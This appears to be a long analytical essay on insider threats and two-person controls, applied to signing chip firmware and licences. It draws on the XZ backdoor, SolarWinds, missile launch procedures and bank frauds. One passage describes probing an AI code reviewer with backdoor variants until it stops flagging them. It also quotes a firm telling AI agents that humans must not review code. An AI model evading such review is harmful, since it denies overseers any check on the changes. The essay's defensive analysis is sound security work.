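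Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). Unlike Fahd and Lapsus$, who looked for employees who already had access, Jia Tan spent more than a year earning it, which suggests an organisation able to wait that long, perhaps a government. A chipmaker would know its developers' legal names, but an employee who intended from the start to plant a backdoor could build trust in the same way.

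### A release that differed from its source

Anyone could read the source code of XZ Utils in a public repository. But most Linux distributors, which package Linux together with other programs, built the software from a release archive that the maintainer prepared for each version. These archives normally contain some files that are not in the repository, so a difference between the two did not look suspicious. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor among test files in the repository, but the part that activated it was only in the archives.

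Jia Tan created and signed both archives, according to *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement on the Tukaani project's website. Checking the signatures would not have exposed the tampering. Björn Persson noted on a mailing list for Fedora, a Linux distributor, that Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023 and that the same key had apparently signed the new archives.

The first backdoored release came out on 24 February 2024. It affected OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely, and would have let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. The backdoor responded only to someone with a particular private key, so no amount of testing without that key could have triggered it.

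Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a rejected login took 0.299 seconds with the old version and 0.807 seconds with the new one. He had also noticed the testing tool's errors. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and alerted the distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Collin then had to check nearly three years of changes, and published clean releases at the end of May.

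Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by measuring how the program behaved. If the backdoor had run faster, he might not have investigated, and the distributors might have shipped it to ordinary users.

### SolarWinds and the altered build

The people who attacked SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software, had no legitimate access. They broke into its build system and installed a program that inserted malicious code during each build, according to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software from tampering. SolarWinds then signed the finished product and shipped it as a routine update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it in 2020. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the attack.

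SolarWinds' developers could have reviewed every line of their source code without finding the backdoor, because the attackers added it afterwards.

### What each control covers

SLSA sets out protections in levels, so that buyers and auditors can say how far a software maker has gone. Its build levels rest on provenance, a record of which source code, process and build system produced a file:

- At Level 1, the software maker supplies the record, but anyone can easily forge it.
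- At Level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record, which protects the software from tampering after the build.
- At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the key that signs the records away from the build steps that developers write. This is meant to stop insiders and other attackers from tampering during the build.

In November 2025, SLSA (2025) added levels for source code. Level 1 of SLSA's *Source* requires a system that tracks versions of the code, Level 2 a permanent history of who changed what, and Level 3 automatic enforcement of the organisation's own rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. They must approve the final version, so that a developer cannot get approval and then change the code.

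A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings can produce an identical file. Two builds of the same source usually differ in small ways, for example because the build system stores the time of the build in the file, so developers have to remove these differences first. Several independent parties can then build the software and compare hashes. If the official file has a different hash, either someone has tampered with it or one of the builders has made a mistake.

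If an attacker has a 10% chance of secretly corrupting any one builder, the chance of corrupting three independent builders is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The builders are not independent if they all download the same compromised tool, or if one administrator can log in to all their machines.

| Where someone tampers | Two-person review of the source | Hardened build with provenance | Independent rebuild from the source |
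|---|---|---|---|
| In the source code | May catch it | Does not catch it | Does not catch it |
| In the build system, as at SolarWinds | Does not catch it | Makes it harder | Catches it |
| In a hand-made release archive, as with XZ Utils | Does not catch it | Catches it if users check the record | Catches it |
| In the finished file, before signing | Does not catch it | Catches it if signers check the record | Catches it |

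To detect the XZ Utils backdoor, independent builders would have needed to start from the public repository. If they had all used Jia Tan's archive, they would have produced identical copies of the backdoor and concluded that nothing was wrong. After the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux, another distributor, switched to building from the repository.

If distributors had insisted on provenance, Jia Tan could not have manually added the part of the backdoor that was missing from the repository. Jia Tan could still have put it in the repository, but other developers would have been more likely to notice it there.

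Provenance would have been a less reliable defense than a rebuild against the SolarWinds attack. An attacker who fully controls a build platform, including the key that signs its records, can attach a valid record to a corrupted file. SLSA's *Build* claims only that forging a record at Level 3 is beyond most adversaries, and a foreign intelligence service is more capable than most. SLSA's levels for detecting tampering with the build environment itself are still a draft.

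*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers what a 2-of-3 quorum would have changed if the maintainer, a distributor and an outside auditor had each held a signing key for XZ Utils releases. Jia Tan would have needed to compromise a second key or get another signer to inspect and approve the release. The paper does not claim that this would have prevented the attack. Collin trusted Jia Tan, so he might have signed the same archive without checking it. A signer who built an archive from the repository and compared it with Jia Tan's could have found the extra code.

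### How often reviewers miss flaws

None of the technical controls catches malicious code that a developer submits through the normal process. A company has to rely on someone noticing it, and honest reviewers often miss flaws even when looking for them.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them.

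In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues tested whether 146 people could find a common flaw in which a program fails to check the data it receives. More than two-thirds had at least three years of professional experience. Sixty of the 146 (41%) could not find the flaw even after being told it was there. In a 2022 follow-up experiment, asking reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find a flaw, but also giving them a checklist did not help significantly.

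If each reviewer independently missed a flaw 41% of the time, two reviewers would both miss it about 17% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because competent programmers tend to miss the same flaws.

These experiments probably also understate the danger from a malicious insider, because their participants looked for ordinary mistakes in strangers' code. An insider can disguise a flaw, submit it during a busy week and ask a friendly colleague to review it. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a subtle typo that disabled a security feature in XZ Utils. Collin is recorded as having accepted the change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo.

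### What AI tools do to code review

AI tools now let developers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. The study covers 196,212 of them, by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

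| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company roughly doubled its pull requests per developer, but AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers' preferred estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

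The company's pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which, given the growth in the total, implies that their number rose about ninefold.

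He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is some reassurance about ordinary mistakes but very little about backdoors, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and backdoors are designed to go unnoticed.

Some companies want to go further and stop humans from reviewing code. StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Others argue that people must remain accountable for every change. SLSA's Level 4 supports this view by counting only humans as trusted people, but it also allows an organisation to exempt a trusted automated system from the two-person review rule.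 A chipmaker could therefore claim the highest source level while an exempt AI agent changed its firmware without two people reviewing the code.

AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can afford to run them on every change. But an insider with access to the same tool could privately test versions of a backdoor until the tool no longer flagged it. A human colleague asked to review version after version would soon become suspicious. A chipmaker could use AI to look for flaws in all of its code and still require two people to read any change to secure boot or the licence check. It would also need to limit how many such changes each person reviewed in a day, or the second reviewer would end up approving changes without properly checking them.

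### Closed chip firmware

Freund could trace a slow login to its cause because he could examine XZ Utils and rebuild it. Chipmakers generally keep their firmware source code secret, so a customer who noticed a GPU taking half a second longer to start could report it but would have to rely on the manufacturer to explain why. At a government meeting on software security described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants said that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, whereas users of open-source software can base their trust on the code and the process that produced it.

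SLSA has the same limit. A chipmaker can use it to reduce the risk from its own insiders, but the standard offers no solution if the maker of closed-source software is itself malicious. It suggests that buyers write SLSA requirements into their contracts or ask for an outside auditor to certify the software maker. An auditor who visits once a year might confirm that the chipmaker requires two reviewers, but would be unlikely to notice one bad release.

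An operating licence system would be safer if an independent laboratory rebuilt each firmware release. The chipmaker would give the laboratory its source code and build tools under a confidentiality agreement, or let the laboratory's staff work on the chipmaker's premises. If the laboratory produced an identical file, it would sign the file's hash with its own key. The chips would accept only firmware signed by both the chipmaker and the laboratory. An insider could no longer succeed by corrupting the chipmaker's build servers or swapping the file just before signing.

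The laboratory would also have to read the code, because a rebuild reproduces any backdoor in the source. Petrie preferred outside reviewers because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disrupting its customers. No outside team could study all of a GPU's firmware closely before every release. The chipmaker could make the job manageable by putting the licence check in a small, separate program that it rarely changed. The hardware would have to prevent the rest of the firmware from altering or bypassing that program, since otherwise an insider would put the backdoor there instead.

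Publishing the source code of the licence check would let many more people look for backdoors. It would also help smugglers look for weaknesses, and they would have more money at stake than most volunteers. But a chipmaker cannot count on keeping the code secret, as the leak of Intel's Alder Lake firmware code showed. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the licence check and the tools for rebuilding it while keeping the rest of the firmware private.

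Rebuilding and reading each release would delay it, and customers would tolerate that for a routine update but not for an urgent security fix. Jia Tan released the backdoor during a busy period for the project, shortly before two major Linux distributors were due to publish new versions. An insider at a chipmaker could hide a backdoor in an emergency fix and ask to skip the laboratory's check. The chipmaker could reduce that risk by keeping emergency fixes very small and having the laboratory check them first. If it let a fix skip the check, someone outside the firmware team would have to approve the exception, and the laboratory would have to rebuild the release within days.

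## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons and secret cryptographic keys

A second signer helps only if the first can't act without them and the second can tell when something is wrong. The US Air Force has been trying to meet both conditions since the early 1960s, when it first put Minuteman nuclear missiles on alert. It now has 400 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). In 1985, the FBI broke up a spy ring that had spent about 17 years selling the Soviet Union the secret keys that protect US military communications. The military then tightened its two-person rules for those keys.

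### How a crew launches a Minuteman missile

Two officers staff each launch control centre, an underground capsule that controls ten missiles. Crews called it the "no-lone zone" because nobody could enter it alone, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of the missile bases in South Dakota. That history and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describe how a launch would have worked during the Cold War:

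1. A coded order arrives over the speaker. Both officers check it against secret codes and must agree that it is genuine.
2. Each officer opens their own padlock on a small red steel box that holds two launch keys.
3. The deputy commander flips a row of switches to arm the missiles. In later years the crew also had to dial in an unlock code.
4. The officers turn their keys at the same moment, in switches 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart.
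5. This counts as one vote. The missiles leave only after a second vote, from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

Today each crew's two officers must use all four hands to turn a key and three other switches together, as Wiese explains for the Air Force in *The myth of the big red button*.

The padlocks and the distance between the switches stop a rogue officer who acts alone. They would not stop an officer who forced the other to help at gunpoint, which was possible in the Cold War because both officers wore revolvers. The second launch centre guards against that, and against two officers who have both taken bribes, because a recruiter would have to corrupt or coerce at least four people in two places.

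Authentication helps keep loyal officers from obeying a forged order, but two corrupt officers would skip it. The unlock code should stop them if they can't get it without a genuine order. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command kept this code at eight zeros in every launch centre until 1977 because it feared that crews would not have the real code in a war. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile.

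An insider might also want to prevent a launch. Several launch centres can together override one that tries to block a valid order, according to Wiese, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the crews are compromised.

Everyone who enters a missile site must affirm that they are not under duress, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* reports. The guard's question gives coerced officers a chance to raise the alarm before they reach the capsule, which a colleague might never offer them. Someone whose family is being held hostage might well lie, however.

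The president alone decides whether to launch. In these steps, the crew checks only that the order really came from the president, not whether it is a good one. Similarly, if two operators who sign a chip licence checked only that the licensing department had approved it, they would stop a forged request but not one that the department had approved corruptly.

The second launch centre is also less independent than it looks. Former officers told the National Park Service about a man who wanted to listen to a football game on the radio system that headquarters used for unannounced checks. An officer at another launch centre agreed to answer the check in his name and telephone him with any message. This was much less serious than conspiring to launch a missile, but the two men deceived headquarters about who was listening even though they were in separate capsules.

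### The Walker spy ring and the rules for keys

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The most valuable secrets he sold were key lists, the printed settings that Navy operators used to encrypt messages. He could often handle the lists alone, which let him photograph them with a miniature camera. Before he retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access and went on copying keys. He also recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

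The Navy changed its keys regularly, so the ring had to keep stealing new ones. Each theft was in theory another chance to catch them, as each renewal of a chip licence would be. But the thefts continued for about 17 years because copying a list left no trace and often nobody else was in the room.

The military responded by requiring two-person integrity more widely for its most sensitive keys, so that nobody would handle them alone. The safe that holds the keys has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. Equipment that contains a key needs two locking devices and a physical barrier. In a no-lone zone, the two people must keep each other and the protected equipment in sight.

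The Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons also requires each person to know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure by the other. This requirement is easy to meet when two people move a key from one safe to another, because almost anyone would notice a colleague photographing it. A chipmaker could therefore apply the full rule to creating, backing up and moving its signing keys, even though it could not easily find two people able to recognize a backdoor in firmware.

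These rules would have made it much harder for Walker to take his photographs, but he was good at recruiting people close to him. If he had worked every shift with the same partner, he could have focused on recruiting that person. Choosing pairs at random shortly before each session would make such recruitment harder, as random approvers would have done at AT&T.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which produces many of the military's keys, still had too few controls on its computer administrators in 2013. Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as an administrator, copied a huge number of secret documents and gave many to journalists. That June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for administrators.

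Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly carried out its reforms. It had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently secure the server racks inside them and had no guidance on managing the keys. Unsecured racks weaken the protection that two-person access provides. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. A chip company that announces a two-person rule should expect auditors to check its physical security.

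### Minot, Malmstrom and the open doors

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and had meant to remove all their nuclear warheads, but six missiles still carried one. The bomber stood on the runway apron overnight and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized that six nuclear weapons had left the storage area.

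At least four groups should have noticed the mistake. The crew that took the missiles out of storage, the people who towed them to the aircraft, and those who loaded them all failed to check them properly. The bomber's navigator examined only the six on one side, which had dummy warheads. Recognizing the mistake took no rare skill, because an airman could see what each missile carried through a small window in it.

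The four checks probably offered much less protection than four independent checks would have, because each group had reason to believe that the previous group had done its job. Symantec's reviewers made a similar assumption when they approved test certificates for colleagues.

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly knowledge test. Investigators had found the evidence while looking into drug use. By the end of the month, the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, about half of the roughly 190 at the base, for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet. Most could have passed honestly, but their commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, and many officers felt they needed 100%.

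If the Air Force had paired those 190 officers at random, both members of a crew would have been under suspicion about 23% of the time. People who would help a friend with a test might still report that friend for tampering with a missile, so the share of crews that would have hidden something worse could be lower. But the figure suggests that a two-person rule weakens quickly once a minor breach becomes normal, because neither person can report the other without admitting their own part.

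Crews also broke the rule that both officers must be awake when the capsule's blast door is open, though one may sleep during a shift while it is closed. In April and May 2013, crews at Minot and Malmstrom left the door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two authorized people were present each time, but only one could have noticed a problem.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

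Many organisations respond to failures like these by adding another check. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned against doing so automatically. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), he argued that extra guards at nuclear sites could make them less safe. He gave three reasons:

- Common failures: one fault can defeat every safeguard at once, and each new guard might be the traitor who causes it.
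- Shirking: people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too.
- Overconfidence: managers who feel safer take more risks.

Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, a few months after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists. Officials had added security staff, mainly to stop outside attackers. Some suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. One of the killers was a long-standing favourite and the other a recent addition, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). In one database of thefts from non-nuclear guarded sites, guards were responsible for 41%.

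In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. It crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, though the crash alone can't show that fewer would have done better.

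How much shirking matters depends on how steeply each person's effort falls. Suppose that a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. If n guards each succeed with probability e, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Sagan assumed for illustration that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that it would be more plausible to multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps by 0.95. The formula gives these results:

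| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. The effect of adding more guards after that depends on the assumption, and under Sagan's they make the site less safe. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are, and suggested measuring them in mock attacks. He also noted that a site needs enough staff to have a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

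Adding people to a signing office has a similar drawback, because it makes the office easier to corrupt unless the quorum also rises. Suppose that each signer has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, and that any two signers together can use the key. With only two signers, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%. If the office has ten signers to cover holidays and night shifts, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 0.43%, or 43 times as high. Requiring three signers instead of two would bring the chance that enough of them are corrupt back down to about 0.01%.

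Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. With infiltration, security fell as the guard force grew, because managers could not supervise the new guards as closely as the old ones. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltration worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the site more exposed to an infiltrator. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's own hypotheses, so the results show that the argument is consistent, but not that real guards behave this way. He also cites Yellman, who thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

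### Pairs who break the rule together

Bunn and Sagan collected insider cases from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants. Several insiders conspired in about 10% of the crimes in one database they cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 1998, according to Russian officials, a group at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

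A gang can also defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people. In 2004, thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. Men dressed as police officers went to the homes of two employees, took their families hostage and forced both employees to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the employees of taking part in the plot, but a court acquitted him.

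The bank's two-person rule worked as intended, since neither authorized person could have opened the vault alone, but the gang got both to open it by taking two sets of hostages. To resist this kind of coercion, a signing office could keep the second signer's name secret, put that person in another city or delay every unusual signature by a day. The delay would help most, because a gang would have to hold its hostages for longer while relatives, neighbours and employers began to ask where they were.

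Tests of a security rule can be as unreliable as the rule itself. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guards' employer told them up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. Some guards reportedly disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so that hits wouldn't register. The company earned $2.2 million in bonuses for performance in such exercises. If a signing office plants a fake request to test whether the second signer notices, neither the signers nor anyone whose bonus depends on the result should know when to expect it.

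The equipment that supports a two-person rule may also be weaker than it looks. Researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tested without the usual inspections revealing it. They used materials from hardware shops and needed about five minutes on average. A backup key in a sealed bag is therefore not under two-person control if one person can spend time alone with the bag.

### Are these just faults of execution?

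A defender of two-person rules can reply that most of these failures came from people who broke the rules. If any of the four groups at Minot had done its job, the bomber would not have taken off. The officers at Malmstrom knew cheating was wrong, and the NSA could have locked its racks. On this view, the remedy is better training and stricter supervision, and Sagan's argument is a warning about bad managers.

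The reply fits Minot and the NSA fairly well. It doesn't fit the Northern Bank, where both employees followed the procedure, or much of Walker's spying, which succeeded because he was allowed to be alone with the keys. Malmstrom falls in between. The officers broke the rules, but the Air Force had given them a strong reason to break them and then relied on them to report one another. Half of the workforce came under suspicion, so the fault can't lie only with individuals.

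People also break two-person rules in predictable ways. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in the way of their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. If Blair was right that Strategic Air Command set the unlock code to eight zeros, it did the same, because its first duty was to be able to launch. A designer who knows that tired, busy or loyal people will skip a step should treat that as a weakness of the design.

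The missile force's experience suggests one way to do this. In the failures at Minot and Malmstrom, people neglected steps that relied on their attention or honesty, such as looking through a window, taking a test or staying awake. The distance between the launch switches doesn't rely on either. There is no public record of an unauthorized Minuteman launch or of a serious attempt at one, so the switches have never had a real test.

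A signing office could copy this approach by configuring the HSM to sign only after two people have used separate smart cards in separate rooms. This would reliably prevent one person from signing alone, but they could still both approve a request without reading it.

### What a company lacks

Missile crews practise launches constantly, but according to the U.S. Department of War, no officer has ever received an order to launch a nuclear-armed Minuteman III at an enemy. A real order would therefore get a crew's full attention. By contrast, under Petrie's design, each chip in constant use would need a new licence about every eight days, so approving licences would soon become routine.

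Routine alerts can make even armed guards careless. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and began hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, so the guards were slow to respond. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

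Firmware releases are much rarer than licences would be, and creating a new signing key is rarer still. A chipmaker could therefore realistically handle both as a missile crew would handle a launch, with two trained people, a written script and a second team elsewhere. A chipmaker can also usually wait until the next day if either person has doubts, whereas the Air Force must be able to launch within minutes.

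Military discipline is harder to reproduce. An officer who disobeys can face a court martial, while a company can usually only dismiss or sue an employee who hasn't committed a crime. The Air Force also has legal authority to screen and monitor its crews through its Personnel Reliability Program. But discipline did not prevent the failures at Minot or Malmstrom, and it may have discouraged some junior officers from reporting their colleagues or questioning their commanders. An engineer who can easily find another job may be more willing to refuse a suspicious request.

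Missile officers also can't resign whenever they like, and they spend 24-hour shifts behind an eight-ton door, where a recruiter would struggle to reach them. A company's signers go home every evening and can leave for a competitor with detailed knowledge of how the signing system works. If a signer left, the company would need to cancel their access the same day and change any combination or procedure they could exploit.

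The Air Force also had enough trained people to keep Malmstrom's missiles on alert after suspending 92 officers. A chipmaker with a 3-of-5 quorum could not sign anything after suspending three signers. Its managers would then be under pressure to let a suspect keep signing or to lower the quorum. To avoid that choice, the company would have to train replacements in advance and give them access to the key only when it needed them.

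## Dual control in banks: two frauds and the experiments on collusion

A bank resembles a chipmaker more closely than a missile force does. Bank clerks approve so many transactions that the work becomes routine, yet two of them together may be able to move millions of dollars. Banks have long relied on dual control, but employees at South Africa's Postbank and India's Punjab National Bank got around it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether two people are harder to corrupt than one, and often found that they are not.

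### Makers and checkers

Under the maker-checker rule, one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) approves it before it takes effect. It is a form of the four-eyes principle, which Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) describe as requiring two employees to approve the same decision or transaction. The bank's software usually enforces the rule by rejecting any approval from the account that made the entry. The software can't detect whether the checker has read the entry, or whether one person is using both accounts.

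David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned such habits into a theory in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military computer security dealt mainly with keeping secrets, whereas a business cares most about keeping its records correct. An office that signs chip licences has to keep its key secret, but it also needs correct records, because an insider who gets a false application approved has corrupted a record without learning any secret.

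Their model has two main parts. Employees may change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, for example by matching every debit with a credit. The business also divides each process among several people. In a purchase, one person orders the goods, a second records their arrival, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could pay a fake supplier for goods that never came.

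Dividing the work helps because someone can check the records against the things they describe. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that a company can count its stock and cash and compare them with the figures in the computer. The paperwork for Flying Tiger's 130 servers was consistent enough to get them released, and only a count at the data centre would have exposed it.

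Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a program should not be allowed to run it. In a signing office, the engineer who maintains the signing software would therefore not have an operator's smart card. They accepted that employees who collude can defeat the arrangement, and suggested choosing people at random for sensitive tasks, so that colluders would be assigned together only by chance.

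Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Others found the paper's detailed rules too rigid. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible separation of duties but met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US Defense Department's criteria.

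Nash and Poland were interested in dynamic separation of duties, in which the software uses the record of who has already handled a transaction to determine who may approve it. Any employee can approve entries other than their own. This suits a small signing office because work can continue when someone is ill. But two colleagues can agree to approve each other's bad requests. Fixed roles prevent this, although they also make it easier for a recruiter to work out whom to bribe.

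### Splitting a key

The payment card industry's security standards require dual control and split knowledge when people handle secret keys in readable form. Cutting a key in half would be a poor way to split it, because someone who knew half of a 128-bit key would have only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try, and a government could realistically search that many.

Banks instead use components that are each as long as the key and combine them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the key is 1011. The bank picks a random first component, 0110, and calculates the second, 1101, so that combining the two gives 1011. Someone who has only the first component learns nothing about the key, because every possible key would match some second component. A real key is much longer, and the bank may use three components.

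Each component has its own custodian. The custodians enter their components into the HSM one after another, without seeing anyone else's, and the HSM combines them internally. The protection fails if one person collects all the components, or if any machine releases the finished key.

### Postbank's master key

Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's Post Office, pays social grants to millions of people. In December 2018, someone printed the bank's master key on paper at its old data centre in Pretoria, according to *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* (Cimpanu, 2020). The bank suspected its own employees. This account comes from an internal security audit that the Sunday Times of South Africa obtained, so there is less public evidence than a court case would provide.

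From March to December 2019, the thieves made more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions and took over 56 million rand ($3.2 million), as reported in WeeTracker's *Exposing The USD 58 Mn Mess Made By Rogue Employees* (2020). Most of the money came from the cards of people on social benefits, according to Finextra's *Rogue Postbank employees steal master encryption key*. Postbank expected to spend about a billion rand ($58 million), roughly 18 times what the thieves took, on replacing some 12 million cards.

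One key could do so much damage because it protected the others. Cryptomathic, a company that sells key-management products, describes it as a host master key, which the bank used to generate and protect all the keys on its systems. Banks commonly encrypt their working keys and keep the master key inside HSMs. Anyone with the unencrypted master key and a copy of the encrypted keys can decrypt them all. A chipmaker's HSM backups may depend on a similar key, which would then need the same protection as the signing key.

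Under the card industry's rules, no single person should have been able to see the whole key. *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a Sunday Times report that the bank's encrypted key was printed unencrypted, so someone must have decrypted it or combined its components. News reports do not explain who did this, how many people helped or whether Postbank had split the key.

A data-centre move in July 2018 had apparently exposed the key, according to The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020). During a move, staff open equipment that normally stays locked and follow procedures they have rarely practised. A bank can create a new key at its new site and retire the old one, but a chipmaker can't do this if its chips permanently trust one key. Two people would then have to guard that key until it was in place at the new site and they had destroyed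 every copy at the old one.

Postbank took until December 2019 to establish the scale of the fraud. The breach affected between eight and ten million grant recipients, according to CPO Magazine's *South Africa's Postbank replaces 12 million bank cards after internal security breach*. If each recipient made one withdrawal a month, the fraudulent transactions were about 0.03% of the total. Postbank's thieves could hide among ordinary payments, whereas AT&T noticed the malware on its network because unlock requests surged.

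### Punjab National Bank's unrecorded guarantees

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank (PNB), one of India's largest state-owned banks, told the country's stock exchanges that it had found about $1.77 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. The total later rose to about $2 billion. Most of it involved letters of undertaking, in which PNB promised to repay loans that overseas branches of other Indian banks made to importers if the importers did not repay them.

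The branch sent these guarantees over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions and other messages. An employee was supposed to record each guarantee separately in the core banking system, which held PNB's accounts and customers' credit limits. The two systems were not connected. India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) accused Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, of sending guarantees for companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi without recording them. Both men have denied wrongdoing.

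The lending banks had a genuine message from PNB, but PNB's own books showed no debt. Loans backed by new guarantees allegedly repaid the earlier ones, so the lenders had little reason to complain. The scheme ran from 2011 to 2017.

PNB had three controls on paper that should have stopped it:

- Maker-checker: a SWIFT message needed more than one employee. The CBI also arrested Manoj Kharat, a far more junior employee at the branch, and accused him of working with Shetty.
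- Rotation: bank officials in posts like Shetty's were supposed to move every few years, but he stayed at the branch for about seven.
- Reconciliation: staff should have compared the SWIFT messages with the core system. India's central bank said it had warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

If the bank had compared its outgoing messages with its core system every evening, it would have found the first guarantee missing from that system within a day. Matching signatures to approved requests would expose a forged chip licence in the same way.

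The bank discovered the scheme after Shetty retired in May 2017. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked the branch for new guarantees, and the staff who now handled these requests wanted cash to cover the full amount. The companies objected that they had never been asked for it before. Staff looked for the earlier guarantees in the core system and found none. A compulsory transfer after three years might have exposed the fraud in the same way, when far less money was at risk.

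The central bank then ordered banks to connect SWIFT to their core systems. A signing office could do the same by letting its HSM sign only licences already in the approvals register. An insider would then have to create a false entry, which auditors could find, instead of leaving no entry.

### Pairs who lie together

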